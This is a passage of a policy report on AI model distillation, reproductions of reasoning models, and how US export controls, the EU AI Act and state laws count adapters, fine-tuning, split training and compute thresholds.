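| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% |

So a tenth of DeepSeek's data was enough to match its result, and about a thousand carefully chosen examples were enough to come within 16 points of it. Some of the reproductions had an advantage because they began with a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reproductions did much worse with small models. DeepSeek's version with 7 billion weights scored 55.5%, and the four reproductions of that size in the survey scored between 20.0% and 36.7%.

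Other groups repeated the reinforcement learning, with published sets of about 5,000 to 130,000 problems. None of the projects that the survey compares started from a model larger than 72 billion weights. R1 has 671 billion, and its developers built it on an earlier base model, DeepSeek-V3. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that training that base model took 55 days on 2,048 GPUs and cost $5.6 million. The other groups recreated the last stage of the work in a few months from a public description. They did not have to pay to train a base model, because companies such as Alibaba had already released good ones.

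### Training on another model's answers

Most of those projects used distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original technique, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't reveal enough for that, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so outsiders train on the written answers. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca team bought 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and fine-tuned LLaMA on them for less than $100.

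The student learns more when the answers include the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on output from three commercial models. On the GSM8K word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers only, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions. Part of the gain probably came from learning how to present an answer, since the starting score was so low. On the harder MATH test, the student scored 11% after training on answers only and 12% to 16% after training on worked solutions. A developer that hides its model's reasoning from customers therefore makes distillation harder, but not impossible.

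Larger students keep more of the teacher's ability, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, while its students with 32, 7 and 1.5 billion weights scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the students scored 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%. The two larger students lost proportionally more on GPQA than on the easier mathematics test MATH, where even the 7-billion-weight student scored 92.8% against R1's 97.3%. This fits the finding that adapters need much more room for facts than for skills.

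Training on the dataset is fairly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, one pass through those tokens with a 32-billion-weight student takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1 itself. At the chip prices and efficiencies assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a pass would cost about $900 to $4,300. Obtaining the answers can cost far more. 4 billion tokens cost $100,000 at the list price for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ($25 per million tokens), or half that with the discount for bulk requests.

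A narrow skill needs much less. NSPDI's *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation*, from a research group at the University of Virginia, describes using 1,500 papers to train Llama adapters to summarise technical papers as Claude does. The group estimates that summarising 100,000 papers with Claude costs about $2,000, so 1,500 summaries would cost about $30. The resulting model runs on one consumer GPU with no internet connection, but the group warns that standard automated tests gave misleading accuracy grades.

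Distillation cannot easily take a student far beyond its existing abilities. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) examined a variant in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them token by token. Students improved mostly on problems they could already solve in some of many attempts. The set of problems they could solve at all hardly changed, and it lost more problems than it gained. The models were small, so larger students might gain more. This variant needs the teacher's probabilities, so it mainly suits developers working with their own models or open-weight ones. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a report from the Qwen team that the variant gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the GPU hours.

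The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should also check which abilities a student model has lost, because matching the teacher on one main test can hide losses elsewhere. A student's high score on a mathematics test is therefore weak evidence for a regulator that it has the teacher's other abilities, including the dangerous ones.

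Estimates of distillation's overall benefit differ somewhat. Epoch AI judges, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation could cut a developer's training compute several-fold for a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks its contribution is shrinking. He describes the first round of training on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process in which reinforcement learning provides a growing share of the final performance. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the student has to generate its own attempts. He adds that the strongest available model is often not the best teacher. These views are compatible if distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, which is the example Lambert gives.

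Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects estimates that the two largest of these collections came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of the fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3. It considers this enough to improve a model meaningfully, but not crucial to the companies' results.

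### What the recipient still has to supply

The forms of delivery differ in price, and also in whether the recipient gets the sender's model or only a similar one.

| What the sender passes on | Size | What the recipient adds | Cost of finishing | What the recipient gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | 26 bytes to more than a gigabyte | The same base model | A download and a short calculation | The sender's model |
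| Weight difference | Up to the size of the model | The same base model, exact to the bit | A download and a short calculation | The sender's model |
| Seed for a perturbation | A few bytes | The same base model and random-number program | A short calculation | The sender's altered model, so far seldom much better than the base model |
| Distillation dataset | About 1,000 to 1.4 million answers | Any suitable base model and a fine-tuning run | About $900 to $4,300 per pass for 4 billion tokens and 32 billion weights | A different model with some of the teacher's abilities |
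| Full recipe | Code and settings, plus up to trillions of tokens of data | All the computation | $73 (GPT-2 level), $6,900 (Puro-2B) or $2.75 million (Olmo 3) | A different model, usually about as capable |

Company budgets give a rough idea of how much experimenting a full recipe would save. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% of the budgets of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. The rest went on work such as trial runs, unreleased models and generating training data. In principle, a good recipe could spare a competitor most of this spending. But the two smaller companies were following the leaders and still spent most of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that published papers and rumours are a poor substitute for a complete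 recipe. Three companies are too few to show how much a complete recipe would save.

Just knowing that something works also helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

The recipient still needs the data. A recipe that names public datasets depends on the recipient's access to them, and Luo and colleagues warn that parts of their own collection carry restrictive licences. DeepSeek never published the 800,000 examples it used to train its smaller models, so other groups had to produce their own by putting questions to R1.

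Above all, the recipient needs compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold per year, which is faster than most estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Each new generation of frontier recipes therefore takes more compute to follow than the last, even though older models take less and less compute to match.

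## Export controls: what the texts say about weights, parts and know-how

The scarcity of compute was also central to the first American export control on model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned that a hostile country with a frontier model's architecture and code could do little without the weights, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. BIS therefore required licences to export the chips and the weights, but did not restrict the know-how for training a model.

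### Entry 4E091

The Export Administration Regulations give each controlled item a code, which exporters use to check where they need a licence. The Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091, headed "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". The E marks the item as technology rather than equipment or software. Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse outside a group of 18 partners such as Japan and Germany. Companies with headquarters in the partner countries could usually receive the weights without a licence if they stored them securely.

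The entry defines "parameters" as any values learned during training, and "operations" as the arithmetic of the original training and all later training, including fine-tuning. Operations exclude collecting and preparing data. BIS's worked example comes to the usual six operations per weight for each piece of training data. By that count, Olmo 3 is at about a hundredth of the threshold. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because people around the world already held the weights of models below it, and foreign developers offered similar models.

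Two notes then exempted many models from the entry. The first exempted any model whose weights the developer had "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. It also exempted models derived from a published one, provided the additional training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the operative text.) BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and 25% of that is 2.5 × 10^25, so at the time the fixed number was the limit.

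Suppose a company takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total is over the threshold, but the company could sell the unpublished result abroad without a licence. It would need a licence if the fine-tuning took 3 × 10^25. The limit on fine-tuning is generous, equal to about 25 of Olmo 3's main training runs or more than 30,000 of the single distillation passes estimated earlier for a 32-billion-weight student. The count also seems to start again whenever someone publishes an intermediate version.

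The second note exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because there would be no reason to steal a model worse than one available for download. The exemption applied whether the published model was American or foreign, so a strong Chinese release would also have exempted weaker American closed models. BIS also specified that the reference figure should not fall as training methods improved.

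The rule extended to weights made outside the United States on controlled American chips. BIS (2025) added a note that this included weights that somebody later fine-tuned or quantized (stored with fewer digits per number), even on uncontrolled chips. The note is a derivative clause, wording that extends a rule from a model to things made from it. The provisions on American-made weights have no such clause and rely on the two definitions to cover derivatives.

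### Testing the parts against the wording

An adapter fits the definition of parameters, since training produces every number in it. The numbers are less clearly parameters "for" a model trained with 10^26 operations, because training the adapter alone may take a tiny fraction of that. But the entry counts the original training and the fine-tuning together, and the adapter only works as part of the combined model, so the natural reading is that an adapter for a closed frontier model needed a licence. The entry has no minimum size, so a single layer of such a model would also have needed one.

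That result is more sensible than it looks, because the treatment of an adapter depended on its base model, which also determines the completion cost. An adapter for a closed model is useless to nearly everyone except somebody who has stolen the base model. An adapter for an open-weight model was exempt unless its training went over the limit, which no ordinary adapter would approach.

A weight difference is harder to classify. Its numbers come from subtracting one model's weights from another's, and no training step ever set a weight to any of them. A regulator could reply that the difference is what the fine-tuning learned, and would probably win, but the text is unclear on this point. The sparse patches used in reinforcement learning contain actual weights from the modified model, so they are clearly parameters. Two files with the same effect would therefore have been on different legal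 footing. A drafter could have closed the gap by adding "or any data from which those values can be calculated without further training".

A recipe contains no learned values, so 4E091 did not cover it. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing computers and software in the same category of the list. The Diffusion Rule classed weights as technology, not software, so 4E001 doesn't seem to cover instructions for making them. BIS credited "proprietary algorithmic advances" with giving closed models more capability for the same compute, so it knew the instructions were valuable. But the recipient of a frontier recipe would still have needed about 10^26 operations to train the model, which would cost roughly $230 million at the price and efficiency of Olmo 3's main run.

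A seed is a number that somebody picks, so it is not a learned value on any ordinary reading. The list of seeds and scores from an evolution-strategies run is closer to a learned value, because the scores record what the search found. If the base model is open-weight, this distinction makes little difference, since the result would have been exempt anyway.

| What the exporter sends | Is it a "parameter"? | Made from an open-weight model | Made from a closed model above 10^26 |
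| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter | Yes | Exempt up to the limit | Licence |
| Weight difference | Unclear | Exempt up to the limit | Probably a licence |
| Sparse patch | Yes | Exempt up to the limit | Licence |
| Recipe | No | No licence | No licence |
| Seed | No | No licence | Probably no licence |
| The model's answers | No | No licence | No licence, but they could count towards a student's training compute |

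### How the entry disappeared

Nobody had to comply with the entry. Two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, BIS announced that its officials would not enforce the rule and that it would formally rescind it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, according to the compliance-data company Kharon.

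The formal rescission took another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule. BIS sent a rescission to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 19 November 2026, a rule mainly about remote computing removed 4E091 along with most of the Diffusion Rule. Several commentators had long described the entry as rescinded, but it stayed in the regulations until that date. As of December 2026, no entry on the list is written for model weights.

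### The June 2026 letter

Meanwhile, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used another method, a letter to Anthropic, to control access to two new models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general release and Mythos 5 as a version for vetted organisations, with some cybersecurity safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare calls this the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

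The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, disagreed and described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable.

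Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something, without a public rule-making. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality.

On 26 June Commerce allowed about 100 organisations to use Mythos 5 again. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. The episode lasted 18 days and produced no ruling on whether the letter was lawful.

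A letter like this can be quick and precise, but this one controls two products by name. The wording that Harvard Law Review quotes requires a licence for the "Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", so it is doubtful whether an adapter, a distilled copy or a successor under another name would need one. An agency can send another letter to a company it can identify, but not to an anonymous uploader.

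### Whether using a model is an export

Under the regulations, sending an item out of the United States is an export. A "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner who is already in the country also counts as exporting it to the foreigner's home country (a "deemed export"). Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but does not see the weights, the architecture or the code.

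BIS's past opinions favour Anthropic where users are abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces them to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It has also held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

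For foreigners inside the country, the dispute is about the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and theoretical or potential access is not one either. The regulations also distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which a computer runs. Showing source code to a foreign colleague in California is a deemed export, but giving them the object code is not, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source.

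A Harvard Law Review piece predicts that Commerce will argue that giving users access to a model is equivalent to releasing it, because they could distill it. The piece argues that if object code doesn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, a chat shouldn't count as one just because someone could use it for distillation.

The comparison is good but incomplete. The object-code exclusion applies only to deemed exports. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so the comparison helps little with users in other countries, where the 2009 line of opinions matters more. Distillation is also a poorer way to obtain a technology than recovering a program's source code, because it produces a different model with some of the teacher's abilities. On the other hand, "theoretical access" poorly describes a company that has already collected millions of answers.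 Commerce would find it easier to defend a control on bulk collection than one on every foreign user.

The same definitions determine how the law treats the weights themselves. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving a person access to them is probably a release. The Diffusion Rule classified weights as technology but exempted employees of companies headquartered in the US or a partner country from the deemed-export requirement. Without that exemption, a laboratory would have needed licences for some of its own researchers. The rule's entry for weights is now gone, so a new control on them would have to address this problem again, probably for adapters too.

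Another theory is that export controls could cover a model's answers. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" for developing or using controlled items, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool could arguably qualify. Just Security treats outputs as a largely neglected question, separate from weights. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user does receive the answer. But the June letter was about the models, and Commerce did not say which answers or controlled items it had in mind.

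Other laws fit no better. Economic sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and one plaintiff has argued that model outputs qualify. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote use. The bill's reach would also depend on what counts as controlled technology, and since November no list entry has controlled a model's weights on the basis of its training compute.

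Treating access as an export would affect many companies besides Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies might have to control every internal tool or automated agent that sends prompts to a controlled model, and check which foreign employees or contractors could use it.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS treated rented computing power differently, putting the new requirement on exports of the physical chips rather than declaring remote access to be an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

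"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of how fast a chip calculates, added up over all the chips. An Nvidia H100 rates about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 of them. That is fewer than the 1,024 chips that trained most of Olmo 3, but about three times the 256 that the Olmo team used for a single fine-tuning run. The rule therefore affects customers who want to train a large model from scratch, but a customer who already has a good base model and wants to modify it can stay under the threshold.

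The measure is a speed, so it does not limit how long a customer may run the chips. At the efficiency of the Olmo team's run, 750 chips of the same kind would train a base model of that size in about nine weeks instead of seven.

Several features of the rule deal directly with splitting, as Morrison Foerster explains:

- The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" taken together. Sites count as linked if their networks let them pool computing power, spread work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they run as one. A digital connection can be enough.
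- The rule applies when the use changes later, for instance when an operator that bought chips for local customers starts renting them to a Chinese company. It does not matter whether the person who now holds the chips took part in the original sale.
- There is no *de minimis* allowance. American export rules normally ignore a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content. Here, an American chip stays under control even after someone builds it into a foreign server.

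The last point is the hardware counterpart of a derivative clause. It is stricter than anything in 4E091, which let people add a great deal of training to a published model before the control applied. It is also easier to apply, because an inspector can find a chip inside a server more easily than a published model inside a derived one.

The definition of linked data centres covers an operator that divides one large cluster among several buildings, but it seems not to cover a customer that rents from unrelated operators, each below the threshold. Training one model across such sites would require them to exchange updates constantly, which might make them "linked", though it is unclear whether a customer's own connection would be enough. The two law firms also describe the total differently. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies" with headquarters in the listed countries, and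 Wiley to compute for "an entity". If the total is per customer, a data centre could serve many Chinese companies and never need a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and how the total is calculated.

The removed Diffusion Rule warned cloud providers that helping a customer from outside the partner countries to train a 4E091 model was a "red flag", and told them to ask whether the customer meant to export the result. Providers therefore had to know something about a model that did not exist yet. Under the new rule, they instead need to know where the customer has its headquarters and how many chips it is using, both of which they can find out.

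### Distillation and know-how

The Diffusion Rule was unusual in counting distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all of that model's training compute too.

For example, suppose a student model takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train and its closed teacher took 2 × 10^26. If 15% of the student's training used the teacher's answers, the student's training would count as more than 2 × 10^26 operations, and its weights would need a licence. At 9%, it would count as 6 × 10^24 operations, and the weights would not need a licence.

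This provision would rarely have affected the kind of distillation that worries American companies. The single pass estimated earlier, for a 32-billion-weight student, takes less than a thousandth of the operations that trained Olmo 3. If the 10% is a share of all the student's training, as the definition of operations suggests, the student would need more than 140 such passes to reach it. The provision mainly affected developers who use another model's text on a large scale in the original training. It also did not cover students whose developers published the weights, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models.

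Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. 4E091 did not address this conduct, because the entry controlled weights, and BIS had said in the same document that it was placing no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. BIS wanted foreign customers to use American models without holding them. That policy is hard to combine with a ban on distillation, because ordinary customers and distillers both send questions and receive text. The provider can look for differences in the volume and pattern of use, and has better information for this than an export official.

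China's export rules can cover know-how itself. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Chinese ministries expanded their catalogue of restricted exports to include technology for personalised content recommendation based on data analysis. ByteDance would then need Beijing's permission to sell the business with its algorithm, whatever form the transfer took. In the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to a new American joint venture, which is to retrain it on American users' data.

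Entry 4E091 would have controlled only the learned weights in the same transfer. The Chinese entry controls the method, so an exporter could not avoid it by withholding the final weights. However, a method is much harder to define than a set of numbers, and wording this broad gives officials wide discretion over ordinary engineering. The Chinese control worked in TikTok's case partly because one company owned the algorithm and needed approval for a large, public sale. A control on know-how would be far weaker against methods that researchers have already published, and American rules generally exclude published information.

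### The case for exempting published weights

Under 4E091's publication exemption, a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but none to publish them online for the whole world. On paper this looks like the control's biggest gap, but few companies would use it to avoid the licence, since they would be giving away the product they wanted to sell. BIS defended the exemption on the grounds that open weights let small research groups study safety, small companies build specialised products such as translation tools for particular languages, and governments examine the risks for themselves. Even From the New World, a newsletter that wanted the Diffusion Rule undone, praised the exemption, because adapting models for poorer countries requires models that are cheap and easy to customise.

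Licensing also depends in practice on a sender who can refuse a recipient, and nobody can do that once a file is on thousands of computers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) makes this point about 4E091. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

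This is a strong argument against requiring licences for adapters, weight differences and recipes for models that are already public. Anyone can download the base model, and the volume of sharing is enormous, mostly by researchers and hobbyists. The exemption also removes a motive for splitting, since a person who may lawfully publish a whole modified model has no need to disguise it as parts. The argument is weaker for the first publication of a powerful model, because that happens once, the developer is usually a known company, and a licence requirement could still stop it. Harvard Law Review connects the exemption with constitutional protection for the free exchange of information, and requiring permission to publish would conflict with that protection more directly than limiting private sales.

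BIS exempted open weights only "for now", partly because the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. That gap has since narrowed in at least one case. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, within one generation of the American frontier. Open models may now be capable enough to deserve control, but an American control would not stop a Chinese company from publishing one, and it would leave users with fewer American alternatives.

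Lawfare's account of the June episode illustrates the second conclusion. One day after Anthropic switched off its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and run it. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the letter, so the release was not really a response to it. But it gave customers who had just lost access to a hosted American model an alternative that no government could switch off.

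That leaves chips as the easiest target for export controls, because they are physical, few companies make them, and training a frontier model takes too many to hide easily. A chip control also applies equally whether a developer's recipe is stolen, published or its own. It does little about adapters, weight differences or modest fine-tuning runs, which need too few chips for the November threshold to matter. Just Security questions whether the assumptions behind the chokepoint strategy still hold. Washington has also applied the strategy unevenly. In January 2026, ten months before Washington tightened the rules on rented chips, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review.

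## Compute thresholds: how the texts count modifications and split training

A small fine-tuning run can avoid chip controls because it needs few chips. A compute threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model, whatever the hardware, so splitting the work should be a less effective way to avoid it. The total is easy to add up when one company does all the training, but when several companies share it, the European and American rules mostly count each company's computation separately.

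### What the European threshold triggers

The AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who falls under each. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only a guide, so a speech transcriber trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify if it can do nothing else well, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold does. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

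The second level begins at 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The duty to notify can arise before training starts, because developers plan their computing budgets in advance. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, but not that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless.

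These duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers the first formal requests on 24 August.

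The guidelines seem not to have changed since they came out. The official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes, since it describes the same 10^23 criterion and open-source exemptions.

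The Commission proposed amending the Act itself in November 2025. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but not the articles between them, which contain the 10^25 presumption and the providers' duties. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the regulation does not postpone those duties.

One of its changes is relevant to splitting, though it concerns supervision rather than compute. The AI Office already supervised products built on a general-purpose model when the same provider had developed both. It now also supervises them when the model's developer and the product's developer belong to the same corporate group. With some exceptions, a company can no longer shift supervision of a product to a national regulator by keeping the model in one subsidiary and the product in another.

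### What counts as training compute

For the 10^25 test, the Commission expects providers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. An annex to its guidelines gives examples.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not have to count |
| --- | --- |
| Original training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
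| Training any existing weights that the developer starts from or merges in | Training a teacher model used in distillation |
| | Failed experiments, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers |

The entry on existing weights matters most for split training. A developer who starts from someone else's model, or averages several models into one, must count the compute used to train the originals. Loading a finished model and renaming it does not reset the count.

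Distillation is treated more leniently. If a closed teacher with a trillion weights generates the 4 billion tokens in the earlier distillation example, at two operations per weight per token, this takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP. That is ten times as much as one training pass for the 32-billion-weight student, but less than a thousandth of the threshold. The teacher's own training doesn't count, even if it took 10^26 FLOP. If the answers are publicly accessible, generating them doesn't count either, because developers may be unable to tell them from other public text. The withdrawn American entry 4E091 was much stricter, since it could add a closed teacher's entire training compute to the student's.

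A provider may use any method of estimation, provided the result is accurate to within 30%.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its model after the large pre-training run starts, whether before or after release, as work on the same model. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf. A provider that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24 has therefore crossed the threshold and must notify the Commission.

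The rules differ for a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original developer who changes the model. A modifier becomes the provider of the new version only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is a modification that uses a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents that figure almost as a fixed rule, but the guidelines leave room to treat a smaller modification as significant.

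If an unrelated company added the 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the example above, its compute would equal 22% of the original amount, and it would normally not become a provider. The modified model would be over 10^25 FLOP, but nobody would have to notify the Commission, because the annex's rule for adding the two amounts together binds only providers.

The Commission expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to involve a lot of new data and to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. But the fraction gives odd results when converted to money. At the price and efficiency of Olmo 3's main run, spending about $77,000 on further training of a 10^23 FLOP model reaches the threshold, while spending $20 million on a 3 × 10^25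 FLOP model does not.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on the full second level of duties.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

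Because the test measures computation, it gives the same result whether the modifier publishes full weights, a weight difference or an adapter. It is less clear that someone who distributes only an adapter has put a modified *model* on the market, the act that makes someone a provider. The question will rarely come up, because the threshold is high. A third of Olmo 3's main run is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 450 times the compute of the single distillation pass in the earlier example.

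### Three firms in a row

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights. Three unrelated firms then train it further in sequence, each adding 9 × 10^24 FLOP to the previous version.

| Stage | Running total (FLOP) | Added, as a share of the original | Added, as a share of the version the firm started from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.0 × 10^25 | – | – |
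| First firm | 3.9 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% |
| Second firm | 4.8 × 10^25 | 30% | 23% |
| Third firm | 5.7 × 10^25 | 30% | 19% |

None of the firms passes one third, whichever way the share is calculated. Yet the final model has had nearly twice the original's training compute, and the only company with systemic-risk duties is the original developer, which may not know that the third firm exists. The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications by different firms. They also don't settle whether "the original model" means the first one or the latest version. If it means the latest version, the amount of compute a firm can add grows with each modification, and three firms that each stayed just under a third could together bring the total to about 2.4 times the original.

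If the original developer never disclosed its training compute and the firms cannot estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each firm is well over that, so all three become providers with systemic-risk duties. Whether the guidelines impose these duties on them therefore depends on how much the original developer published. This gives a modifier a good reason to look for an estimate, and the 30% margin makes a convenient one easier to defend. An addition reported as 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range is more than a third of the original.

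Hiring contractors doesn't avoid the rules. If one downstream firm hires three others to do the same work and releases the result under its own name, it has had the model developed for it. Its modification totals 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of the original, so it becomes a provider. If the contractors work for the original developer, their training is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer must keep its risk assessment up to date.

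It is hard to tell a contractor from an independent firm. The Commission decides case by case and suggests looking at who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service. Three firms secretly coordinating would look independent unless an investigator found the contracts or the payments.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. A developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

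SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that builds up its own model in stages therefore cannot stay below the threshold by calling the later stages fine-tuning. But a person is a "frontier developer" only if that person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A firm that adds a moderate amount of computing power to somebody else's model has not crossed it, however large the combined total.

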